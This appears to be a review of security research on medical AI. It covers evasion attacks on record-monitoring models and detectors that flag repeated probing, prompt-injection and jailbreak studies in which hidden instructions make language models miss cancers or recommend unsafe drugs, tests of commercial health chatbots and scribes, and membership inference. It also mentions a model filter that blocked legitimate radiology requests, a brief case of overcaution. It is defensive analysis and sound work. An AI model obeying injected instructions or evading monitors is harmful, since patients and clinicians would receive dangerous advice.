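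The Michigan log allows a fairer estimate. It records 4.5 million accesses across about 500,000 employee-patient pairs, or about nine per pair. If the log in the attack study includes repeat accesses at the same rate, the physician's 140 patients account for 1,260 accesses, about 5% of what the attacker needs. If it counts each pair only once, the number stays at 140, or falls if the physician sees the same inpatients every day. The conclusion would therefore hold even if the calculation were off by a factor of nine.

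The sum leaves out what staff know about their colleagues' work. A nurse on a small ward can often guess who opens whose record. But 3,303 people used the records of those 382 newborn patients, and any one nurse probably didn't know most of them.

The rates of 70% and 25% apply to someone who knows 30% of the log. Eykholt and colleagues report no rate for someone who knows 1% or 5%, so the calculation does not show how often the attack would succeed for a real employee. The attack might fail completely at that level, or it might need only a small, relevant part of the log. Researchers with the same data could test this.

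### The steps that attack papers skip

An intruder must gather information about a system (reconnaissance) and gain access to it before exploiting it. Defenders can interrupt the attack at each step. Eykholt and colleagues argue that most papers on evasion attacks skip straight to exploitation.

Eykholt and colleagues trace this habit to a paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which got around seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. Afterwards, researchers expected any new defence to withstand an attacker who knows how it works and can query the model freely. This is a sensible way to test a defence, but Eykholt and colleagues complain that researchers now make the same assumptions when they present attacks as realistic threats.

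People with that much access often have easier options. In the hospital example, Eykholt and colleagues think the attacker would need someone from IT, who could bypass the detection model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) similarly argues that altering a scan undetected to change a diagnosis takes considerably more effort than altering the patient's record.

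The evidence on real attackers fits this view. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) conclude that attackers use simple tactics. On the phishing websites they studied, the few attempts to fool a detector relied on blurring, cropping and misspelling. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises the same objection for software that detects network intrusions, because outsiders can't see the model's gradients or query it. This evidence could miss successful computed attacks, though, since they might go unnoticed.

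Eykholt and colleagues also looked at four documented cases outside ordinary academic research. Three came from security researchers, and one was a real tax fraud. A server error had exposed the model in one case, and the service answered queries by design in the other three. Software that monitors record access should not expose its model to staff or answer their queries.

### How visible repeated probing is

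An attacker without a copy of the model has to send it many slightly different inputs and observe the outputs. To measure how conspicuous this is, Eykholt and colleagues trained two versions of a network on small everyday pictures, one normally and one with altered pictures as a defence. They attacked each version 100 times with PGD and 100 times with Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. Every attack succeeded, and successive queries were nearly identical. PGD took an average of 7 queries against the ordinary version and 21 against the defended one, while Square Attack took 63 and 72.

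The team then added simple detectors that compare each round of an attack with the previous 50 inputs and raise an alarm if two are too similar. The table shows how many of 100 attacks succeeded before an alarm.

| Detector | PGD, ordinary model | PGD, defended model | Square Attack, ordinary model | Square Attack, defended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference | 35 | 6 | 34 | 24 |
| Locality-sensitive hash | 49 | 13 | 17 | 8 |
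| Blacklight | 41 | 7 | 24 | 13 |

Monitoring helped most when the model also had a defence. PGD often fooled the ordinary model in its first round, before the detector had anything to compare. Fooling the defended model usually took more rounds, which gave the detector something to compare.

Blacklight, the one detector the team checked for false alarms, raised none on 132,467 ordinary pictures and voice commands. Hospitals might see more, because chest X-rays look far more alike than everyday photographs, and two scans of the same patient may differ very little. An attacker who adapted to the detector could get past it almost every time, but would need many more queries and some guesswork about its settings.

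A detector also can only check queries sent to the service it monitors. Someone who has stolen a model can compute an attack on their own computer, so the PGD results apply to an unlikely attacker who has white-box information but still works through the monitored service. As Fenaux and colleagues note, an attacker with a surrogate model contacts the target only to deliver the finished attack. Eykholt and colleagues concede that an attacker could build such a surrogate with ordinary-looking queries.

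An employee would find it even harder to probe software that monitors record access, because they don't see the model's output and may learn that it flagged them only when someone starts an investigation. Each attempt could also be a disciplinary offence.

That deterrent depends on the hospital reviewing its access logs. In 2011, Fabbri and LeFevre found that hospitals commonly checked them only after a complaint or for well-known patients. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that details such as the clinician's role and the days since discharge could improve detection, but that few systems use them. Where monitoring is weak, a curious employee can look at records without having to fool a model.

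### Why test against an attacker who knows everything

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) make the best-known argument for generous assumptions about an attacker's access. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A defender may keep some things secret, such as a key, but only if the secret is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract through queries. A hospital's record of what its staff opened last week fails the first condition because the hospital cannot replace it, although it can retrain its detection model.

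Raff and colleagues consider white-box attacks impractical against most organisations but accept that they become possible after a data theft. Insiders are also a risk. A corrupt IT employee might attack the model rather than bypass it, because someone who can read a model's settings may not have permission to switch it off, and switching it off could leave a trace.

Testing against a powerful attacker also finds rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but a deliberate search might find it quickly.

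If a model withstands a thorough white-box attack, attackers who know less should fail as well. The reverse does not hold, because a monitoring system that no nurse can fool today may fail once its log leaks. A successful white-box attack proves that a weakness exists, but not that anyone can use it in practice. Xu and colleagues' 77% is therefore a reason for a hospital not to rely on this software alone against someone who has obtained both the model and the log.

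To learn whether the software would stop a nurse from snooping in patient records, the hospital needs a test in which the attacker has only a nurse's login and knowledge. If that attack succeeded, the hospital would have an urgent problem. If it failed, the result would hold only as long as the model and the log stayed secret.

Which attackers are realistic also affects whether a defence is worth its cost. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model of accuracy $A$, which every attack fools, with a defended one that is less accurate by $z$ but treats attacked inputs like any others. If $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, and $c_a$ and $c_n$ are the costs of an error on an attacked and a normal input, their comparison favours the defended model when

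$$p\,(A - z)\,c_a > (1-p)\,z\,c_n$$

This ignores the cost of training. Fenaux and colleagues' models made ordinary errors on about 6% of inputs without the defence and 12% with it. If a successful attack did as much harm as an ordinary error, more than 6% of all inputs would have to be attacks before the defence reduced the total harm. If it did 100 times as much harm, one attack in about 1,500 inputs would be enough.

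## Language models that read clinical text and images

A nurse who wanted to fool the record-monitoring software could not see or query the model. Language models are much easier to reach. Patients type directly into health chatbots, and a hospital's model may read referral letters or scans from outside the hospital. Attackers may not need a surrogate model either, because many products run on a few general models that anyone can use for a small fee. Researchers may therefore have tested the same model that a hospital later buys.

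Laboratory results for language models should therefore carry over to clinical systems better than those for X-ray classifiers, at least for the model's answer. The effect on a patient then depends on the product built around the model, and the studies with the most alarming figures tested models without such a product.

### Whose instructions the model follows

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any attached documents or images as one stream of input, and it cannot reliably distinguish commands from material to work on. An attacker can exploit this in plain language, without access to the model's gradients or parameters.

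*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the user types the overriding instructions, from indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in material from someone else. It treats jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get around a model's safeguards, as a related attack. For patient safety, who receives the bad answer matters most. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot usually affects only their own session, while an indirect injection sends the bad answer to someone who doesn't know about the attack, such as a doctor who asked for a summary of a letter.

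### Hidden instructions in cancer images

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a hidden instruction could make a model overlook a cancer. The researchers used images from 18 patients with confirmed, highly visible cancers: nine liver scans, three photographs of melanomas, three endoscopy images and three tissue slides. The attacker could change the text or images sent to the model but had no access to the model itself. The team made 594 attacks on four general-purpose models. The table shows the share of lesions each model missed.

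| Model | No attack | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The team reports how often the models failed without an attack, so the damage from the attack is clear. But the first column also shows that none of these models was fit to rule out cancer. The best one missed about one in six lesions that were supposed to be obvious, so a hospital relying on it would harm patients even without an attack.

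The sample of 18 patients is small, even though each test was repeated three times. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of lesions when the instruction was given in one of the less visible forms, fewer than it missed with no attack, which suggests that these percentages are unstable. That form was also less effective against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the other two models were about as vulnerable to less visible instructions as to obvious ones. Hiding the instruction from staff may therefore weaken the attack against some models.

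Every image contained a cancer, so the study could not measure false alarms. The models also received single images with a request to describe them, whereas a radiologist reading a CT scan has many slices and usually a clinical question to answer.

The team tried three countermeasures: telling the model to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and combining the two. None of them helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instructions reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% (35 of 54) to 27.8% (15 of 54). This drop may understate the defence's effect, because the team counted an attack as successful whenever the model reported nothing abnormal, and this model missed 17% of lesions even without an attack. The attack itself may therefore account for only about 11 of the remaining 27.8 percentage points.

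The team left out a fifth model, Gemini 1.5, because its filter blocked requests to interpret radiology images, whether they were legitimate or part of an attack.

### Newer models and surgical video

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested mostly newer models on 100 short clips of operations and endoscopies. Two members of the earlier team took part. The models performed eight kinds of task, such as spotting bleeding, a polyp or a gauze sponge. The attacker added false instructions to either the text of the request or the video. The table shows the share of correct answers.

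| Model | No attack | Text attack | Attack throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was more robust than its predecessor and sometimes flagged something in the video as inconsistent, but its accuracy still fell by more than a third. When the attack covered only a small part of the clip, its score fell less, to between 0.71 and 0.73.

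This study also included clips without bleeding, so it could measure false alarms. On those clips, false claims of bleeding in the attack lowered Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 90% to 67%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably protect them. On clips that did show bleeding, it raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. Each group had ten clips, so differences of this size are uncertain.

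Zhang and colleagues think an attacker would most likely target the connection between the camera equipment and the model. If the attacker altered only the copy of the images sent to the model, the surgeon would still see the bleeding on the operating-room monitor. A false report that no gauze remains in the patient could be more dangerous, because the surgeon may not see anything that contradicts it.

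### The conversations behind the 94.4% figure

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports a 94.4% success rate for prompt injection in medical conversations. The team wrote 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient describes a complaint, asks for treatment and later asks whether the advice is safe. In the attacked version, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's request before it reached the model. The instructions were meant to make the model give unsuitable advice, ranging from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

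The team tested three small, cheap models and ran each scenario three times per model with the attack and three times without it, for a total of 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls. The table shows how many attacked conversations contained the unsafe recommendation when the model answered the request for treatment and at the end of the conversation.

| Model | Main recommendation | After the safety question |
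|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Only 4 of the 108 controls contained an unsafe recommendation at the first point measured, so the attack clearly worked. By the end, after the patient had asked about safety, the number of unsafe recommendations had fallen by about a quarter. Half of the attacked opioid conversations still ended with unsuitable advice, but so did 10 of the 36 controls, so the attack accounts for about 22 percentage points of that 50%.

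The abstract reports a 91.7% success rate for attacks seeking the most dangerous advice, but this figure appears to be a mistake. It corresponds to 33 of 36 conversations, while the five scenarios in that group account for 45 attacked conversations. The refusals described in the paper are consistent with 42 successes in 45, a slightly higher rate of 93.3%.

In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried a refined attack on three leading models of the time, using only the thalidomide scenario. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the unsafe recommendation in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. These results show that larger models were vulnerable, but five runs per model are too few to estimate a rate. A model that gave the unsafe recommendation half the time would still give it in all five runs about once in 32 sets. Developers have since released newer models, and Lee and colleagues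 note that updates may change the results.

The simulation had no real patients and, as the team acknowledges, no clinician overseeing the advice. It called general models directly, without the filters, drug databases or permission limits that a medical product might add. Thalidomide and oxycodone are prescription drugs, so a patient who believed the chatbot would normally still have to convince a prescriber, but people can buy ginseng themselves. In the ginseng group, all 45 attacks succeeded, and the chatbot still recommended ginseng at the end of 41 conversations. The less dramatic scenarios may therefore be closer to what could happen to a patient using a chatbot alone.

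The study also assumed that the attacker could alter messages on their way to the model, for example through malicious software in the patient's browser. An attacker with that much control might also be able to change the answer on the patient's screen without having to fool the model. The model's weakness matters more when an attacker can supply a document but cannot alter the conversation. Lee and colleagues mention this danger for models that retrieve health records, but their experiment did not include retrieval.

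### Two attacks that alter the image

Attackers can also target these models with small computed changes to an image, similar to those used against X-ray classifiers. Two conference papers from 2026 differ in the kind of access they assume an attacker has.

*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*, from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), assumes an attacker who can query the model repeatedly and see its next-token scores. A language model writes one token at a time and scores every possible next token, and an attacker can learn far more from these scores than from the finished answer. The targets were two versions of MedGemma, Google's open medical model, and one general model. The attack changed over 40% of the answers that had been correct on multiple-choice questions about several kinds of medical image. Unlike the success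 rates of Curl and colleagues, this figure excludes the models' ordinary errors.

Nobody seems to have documented a clinical product that shows these scores to its users. A chat window or a drafted note normally contains only the finished text. Some programming interfaces return scores to developers, so a supplier or a hospital's technical staff might have them. Anyone can download an open model and read the scores from their own copy, so hiding them would give little protection if a hospital product used the same model unchanged. If the supplier had trained the model further, or the product processed images differently, an attack developed on the open copy would have to transfer to the product.

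*When Background Matters*, from the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), assumes an attacker with less access, who prepares the image on surrogate models and needs neither the target's parameters nor its scores. The paper tests six models with 1,000 public images. The two closed commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had attack scores of about 0.4. This score multiplies an AI judge's rating of how misleading the answer was (0.48 for both models) by a measure of how closely the altered image resembled the original (0.85), so it does not mean that 40% of the diagnoses were wrong. The main results contain no ratings for unaltered images, so they do not separate the effect of the attack from the models' ordinary mistakes.

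Common image clean-up methods weakened the attack, lowering the judge's rating from 0.75 to about 0.51 for one general model and from 0.68 to about 0.32 for a medical one. Hospital software that processes images before they reach the model might have a similar effect, but the paper acknowledges that it relied on benchmarks and that real medical data vary more.

### A chatbot and a prescription service

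Doctronic offers a health chatbot to the public and supplies an AI system that renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot. In January 2026, Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, tested the public chatbot through ordinary conversation. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the chatbot tripled a standard dose of the opioid OxyContin, repeated false claims about vaccines and recommended methamphetamine as a treatment.

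Mindgard reported the flaws to Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. On 27 January, Mindgard replied that the flaws remained and that it planned to publish, and Doctronic closed the request again. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Axios that the company welcomes responsible disclosure and tests its systems continually. Neither Axios nor the longer account in MedCity News, *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026), mentions a specific repair.

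Doctronic replied mainly that Mindgard had tested a different version. According to Pavelle, the Utah system takes medications from the patient's records and can only renew what a doctor has already prescribed. It is limited to a fixed list of 190 drugs and cannot change a dose or renew controlled substances such as OxyContin. Separate databases check doses and drug interactions. A manipulated chatbot might therefore accept a tripled dose but be unable to prescribe it. Mindgard said it could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

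The reply is convincing about OxyContin, if the system works as Pavelle describes. A rule in ordinary program code that accepts only listed drugs still applies when somebody talks the model into a different answer, so it is a stronger safeguard than a second language model. Doctronic also uses a second model to watch conversations for risky behaviour. A second model did not help in the experiments by Clusmann and colleagues, although Doctronic's may work differently.

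The fixed rules protect less well against renewing a drug that is on the list but wrong for the patient. In the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the chair of Utah's medical board points out that the 190 drugs include blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. A patient might hide a new symptom to avoid a doctor's visit. That would need no prompt injection, and it could mislead a doctor too. Pavelle doubted that there was much of a black market for drugs such as statins, which is a fair point about theft but doesn't address this risk.

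There are no reports that Mindgard's test affected a patient. Pavelle said the test took place in a single session and did not change the system for other users. Doctronic and Utah's AI office both denied that the findings put patients at risk. These statements all come from the two parties running the pilot. Axios noted that a manipulated session might influence the medical summary that a doctor later reads.

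### Human approval in Utah

In the pilot's first phase, a licensed physician had to approve every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, although early press reports described the pilot as renewing prescriptions without a doctor's direct approval. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter of 21 April, describes this requirement and two later phases. In the second phase, physicians would review renewals soon after they were issued, and in the third, they would check only a random sample. Unusual or contradictory cases go to a physician in every phase. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for the pilot to stop, but the department refused because physicians were still reviewing every decision.

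Protection against an attack would change a lot between these phases. If physicians checked 5% of renewals in the third phase (Utah's letter does not give a figure), a single manipulated renewal would have a 95% chance of passing unseen. Physicians would have a better-than-even chance of seeing at least one only if there were 14 or more. Random checks are good for finding a fault that affects many patients, but they are unlikely to stop one person who has found a way to mislead the system.

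Utah also plans to share with the board how often the AI and the physicians agree. High agreement on ordinary renewals would be reassuring, but it would not show how the system responds to someone trying to deceive it. MedCity News notes that the physicians who review the renewals are Doctronic's own employees. In July the head of Utah's AI office said the system had been too cautious and often referred uncontroversial decisions to doctors. If Doctronic reduces these referrals, it should repeat the adversarial tests, because the referrals are part of the protection.

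Human approval is not a reliable safeguard. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, found that an assistant with harmful instructions raised physicians' rate of harmful decisions from 2% to 49%.

A rough calculation shows how far a laboratory figure can be from the risk in a product. Once an injection has reached the model, the chance that it leads to an unsafe prescription is

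$$P = P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{software allows it}) \times P(\text{doctor approves it})$$

where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have gone the attacker's way. With the 94.4% from Lee and colleagues, software that stops nine out of ten unsafe requests and a doctor who catches half of the rest, about 4.7% would get through. The last two numbers are invented, and nobody has published measured ones for a working product. For a chatbot that recommends ginseng directly to a patient, both checks may be missing, and the laboratory figure could be close to the rate at which injected messages produce bad advice.

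### A scribe in emergency departments

Mindgard also tested Heidi, an AI scribe that drafts notes from consultations. According to Green's *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*, 1,250 doctors and front-line staff use it in New Zealand's emergency departments. The tester, working as a user in their own session, got Heidi to offer diagnoses, which a scribe should not do, and to give instructions for crimes.

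Heidi's head of security replied that the company had already found and fixed the problem before Mindgard contacted it. He said that the published account was overstated, because a user had to manipulate the product deliberately and then act on the result. Health New Zealand called the issue minor and said that it was confined to one test session. It added that the test did not affect other users or connect to Health New Zealand's systems. Heidi and Health New Zealand both said that the test exposed no patient data. Australian media reported that the country's medicines regulator was reviewing the product.

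The company is right that doctors gain little by tricking their own scribe into writing about crime. Mindgard's more relevant concern is that a doctor may trust a scribe's diagnosis because the hospital has approved the software, even though nobody has tested it for diagnosis. This could happen without an attacker if the limits on the product's use are weak.

A scribe processes what the patient says as well as what the doctor says. The press accounts of the Heidi and Doctronic tests describe a user manipulating their own session. They do not mention a test of whether one person's words could corrupt an answer or note meant for someone else, which would be closer to the indirect attacks in the laboratory studies. They also do not name the underlying models, so readers cannot tell from them whether the products ran a model that researchers had already tested.

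Outsiders cannot easily fill this gap. Heidi Health (2026) promises in its disclosure policy not to take legal action against people who report weaknesses in good faith, but it rules out tests on live patient data or production systems without written permission. The restriction is reasonable, but it means the supplier or the hospital has to arrange any test of the complete product, ideally on a separate copy with invented patients and the same permissions as the live system.

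### Agents with access to hospital systems

Permissions matter even more for agents, which are language models that can act in other software as well as write text. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials conducted for Imprivata. Agents were in regular use in 28% of their organisations, and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Of the officials surveyed, 72% said that staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata sells digital security, so it benefits from concern about these numbers, but a hospital cannot test unapproved tools that it doesn't know it has.

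Experts quoted by Bettelheim warn that an outsider could use prompt injection to make a doctor's agent look up sensitive information and move between clinical systems. Bettelheim gives no example of this happening in a hospital. An agent's permissions can also cause harm without an attack. In 2024, a meeting assistant joined a call between physicians in Ontario through an old calendar invitation, transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

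Imprivata's chief medical officer suggests giving an agent access only for a particular task and a limited time. A model could still follow a hidden instruction, but an agent that can read one patient's record for ten minutes could disclose far less than one with a doctor's full login.

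## Finding out whose records trained a model

A diagnostic model returns only a score, but that score can reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Researchers have reached very different conclusions about how much this attack, called membership inference, threatens patients. Chang and colleagues found that an attacker with realistic knowledge did little better than chance against a model that analyzes heart traces. In June 2026, a team led by Moritz Knolle at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) reported in the Nature paper *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* that an attacker could identify some patients almost without error. Both findings can be true, because they concern different attackers and because an average over all patients can hide a few who are badly exposed.

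### When membership reveals a diagnosis

The harm depends on whose records the developer used. Finding someone in a model's training data can reveal their diagnosis if the records came from an HIV clinic, but it may reveal little if they came from a broad population, as Ben Glocker, a member of the Nature team, explains in an article by Ntumba for Imperial College London.

The TUM press release *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026) gives the example of a model that uses blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. The blood test alone does not show that the person has cancer, but if an attacker can show that it was in the training data, the person probably has or had cancer. Knolle imagines an insurer learning this years after a successful treatment and raising the patient's premium without giving the reason.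 None of the accounts cited here describes a real attack of this kind.

The privacy risk also depends on what the attacker already knows. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership does not by itself show a privacy risk, and that an attack would be far more concerning if it needed much less information about the person. In the cancer example, the attacker starts with an ordinary blood test and learns something new. An attacker who had stolen the patient's whole hospital file would probably find the diagnosis there and not need the model.

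### Why models are more confident about training records

A model learns some patterns that apply to patients in general and others that fit only its training records. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* describes the model's higher confidence on those records as a side effect of overfitting, which means fitting the training data too closely.

The heart-trace network that Chang and colleagues used classified 98.57% of its training traces correctly, but only 85.08% of other traces. Suppose an attacker knows the correct answers and guesses "member" whenever the network is right. This guess is correct for 98.57% of members and 14.92% of non-members. If there are equal numbers of both, the attacker's accuracy is

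$$\frac{0.9857 + 0.1492}{2} \approx 0.567$$

Random guessing would score 0.5. But the guess is almost useless against any one person, because it would wrongly identify 85% of the people who were not in the training data as being in it.

A better attack compares the target model's prediction for a record with predictions from models that weren't trained on it. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle describes this as essentially a statistical test of the difference between the two predictions. In a made-up example, models that weren't trained on an unusual heart trace give the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.60 to 0.75, while the hospital's model gives it 0.97. The hospital's model was probably trained on that trace. For a textbook case, every model might give 0.98 or 0.99 whether or not it was trained on the trace, so the attacker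 would learn nothing.

Small datasets tend to make the problem worse. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), models trained on small groups of hospital patients often memorise a lot.

### Two attackers and one set of heart traces

Chang and colleagues reused the public heart traces from their backdoor experiments. They trained the target network on half of the traces, treated the rest as non-members, and then tested two kinds of attacker.

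The well-equipped attacker knew the network's design and had other traces from the same source, and used these to train 16 shadow models, surrogates whose training records the attacker chooses and therefore knows. The other attacker could not train shadow models and had only the target's outputs and knowledge of some of the target's training records, perhaps from having planted them.

The table shows the share of members each attacker identified while wrongly naming 0.1% of non-members as members. AUC measures how well an attack ranks members above non-members.

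| What the attacker had | Members identified | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 16 shadow models | 2.1% | 0.659 |
| 50% of the training records | 6.2% | 0.621 |
| 30% of the training records | 4.7% | 0.600 |
| 10% of the training records | 1.7% | 0.584 |
| 5% of the training records | 2.0% | 0.576 |
| 1% of the training records | 0.2% | 0.539 |

An attacker who knew 1% of the records, or about 43 traces, identified 0.2% of members, compared with 0.1% for blind guessing. The team points out that an attacker could rarely control many training records in a hospital, and concludes that current attacks may not pose a severe privacy risk to heart-trace models. This seems fair for an outsider, but a cloud provider or research partner might know much more of the data.

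The well-equipped attacker did about as well on the medical data as on a standard set of everyday pictures, where the same method identified 1.6% of members and had an AUC of 0.636.

Some of the smaller differences in the table are probably due to chance. With about 4,264 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means wrongly flagging only four of them as members, so a few unusual traces can shift the result. This may be why knowing 5% of the records seemed to work slightly better than knowing 10%.

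Whether 2.1% is dangerous also depends on what share of the people tested were in the training data. If half of them were, about 21 of every 22 people the attack named would be members. If an insurer tested 100,000 applicants and only 100 were members, the attack would correctly name about two people and wrongly name about 100. The attack is therefore better suited to checking a suspicion about someone than to searching a large population.

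### The patients an average hides

The Nature team measured each patient's risk, whereas earlier studies had mostly measured the average risk across a dataset. The team used models trained on seven clinical datasets. According to Physics World, these included one with 21,799 heart traces and another with 377,110 chest X-rays. TUM reports that the attacks failed on a large proportion of the records but could link some patients to a model with nearly 100% certainty.

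A low average can conceal this. Take 1,000 patients, half of whom were in the training data. For 990 of them, the attacker's guess is right half the time, as by tossing a coin. For the other ten, it is right 99% of the time. The average success rate is

$$\frac{990 \times 0.50 + 10 \times 0.99}{1000} = 0.5049$$

With 1,000 guesses, chance would often move the average by more than a percentage point, so a tester who saw 50.5% would reasonably conclude that the attack had failed, even though the ten patients would have almost no protection. The share of members identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate is a better warning. In this example it would be about 1.1%, eleven times what guessing would achieve, though that figure would not show which patients were at risk.

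The 2.1% that Chang and colleagues measured could include a few such patients, but those patients alone cannot explain the AUC of 0.659. If 2% of members were certain to be found and the rest were identified no better than chance, the AUC would be only about 0.51. Many of the traces must also have leaked a little information.

One test on one trained network cannot show whether repeating the training and test would find the same people. In a later paper, *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) show how to measure this for each patient. They trained 200 models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients, so that every patient's records were used to train exactly 100 models. For each patient, they then tested whether the models trained on that patient's records gave different predictions from the models trained without them. As a check, they also grouped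 the models at random and found no significant differences.

The near-chance result for heart traces came from an attacker who knew a few training records but had no comparison models, whereas the Nature team gave its attacker such models. The two teams also used different models and data. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, and neither can be used to predict how the other attacker would have fared. Chang and colleagues could test directly whether comparison models would help an attacker by training their heart-trace network many times and reporting the risk for each patient.

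*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) examined a language model that answers clinical questions and found only a small average difference between members and non-members. Here too, some patients could be much more exposed than the average suggests.

### Unusual patients and larger models

A model can learn what a common condition looks like from thousands of patients, so removing one of them changes little. If only three patients have a rare condition, each of them influences the model heavily. This may explain why the Nature team found higher risks for under-represented groups. According to Nature Asia's *Privacy risks from medical AI models* (2026), these groups included people with rare diseases and people from minority racial groups.

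In one emergency department dataset, records of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, were 126% more common among the highest-risk records than in the dataset as a whole. DHInsights' *In AI training data, underrepresented populations face greater privacy risks* (2026) reports this figure, along with 31% for Black patients and 18% for patients with cancer. These percentages are relative, so if the highest-risk group is the top 1% of records, it would include about 2.3% of Medicaid patients' records, and most of these patients would not be at extreme risk.

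The number of exposed patients also rose with model size. DHInsights reports that the attack was nearly perfect for one patient in 10,000 in the smallest datasets and one in ten in the largest models. Because both the data and the model differ in that comparison, it doesn't show how much of the increase came from model size alone. If the attack always succeeded for one patient in ten and did no better than chance for the rest, its average success rate would still be only about 55%.

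### What the attacker has to obtain

Georg Kaissis, a senior member of the Nature team, says in the TUM press release that an attacker needs three things: access to the target model, the record in question, and computers running models based on the same type of data. He suggests that the attacker might reach the model through a hospital network and get the record through a cyberattack.

Such an attacker would often have an easier way to learn the diagnosis, just as insiders could bypass record-monitoring software instead of fooling it. The attack makes more sense for someone, perhaps an insurer, who has a person's test results but not the rest of the file. That attacker would still need to query the model and see precise probabilities, which is easy if the developer has published the model but much harder if only hospital staff can use it.

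An attacker may not need the exact record from the training data. Knolle and colleagues found that training on a patient's old records could also change a model's predictions on that patient's later ones, though the effect was much weaker. In random forests, predictions changed detectably for 93.53% of the emergency department records used for training, compared with 2.25% of later records. The team did not test whether an attacker could use the later records to identify anyone.

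### What differential privacy guarantees, and what it costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a model. During training, the developer caps each record's effect on the parameters and adds random noise. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record, and $M$ the training procedure. For any set of possible results $S$, the guarantee is

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

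The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the perturbation budget in evasion attacks. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure. If $S$ contains all the results that lead an attacker to say "member", the formula limits the attack directly:

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker can identify a member at most 0.27% of the time, even with perfect knowledge of everyone else's records.

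In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy using 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections. They compared models pretrained on everyday photographs with models pretrained on chest X-rays from MIMIC, the Boston collection. The next table shows the average AUC for diagnosis across the five collections. The second column gives the result of the formula above without $\delta$.

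| Privacy budget | Most members an attack could identify | Pretrained on photographs | Pretrained on X-rays | Pretrained on X-rays with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 0.846 | 0.871 | 0.844 |
| 9 | No limit | 0.726 | 0.830 | 0.779 |
| 6 | 40% | 0.720 | 0.828 | 0.779 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.701 | 0.826 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.668 | 0.821 | 0.772 |

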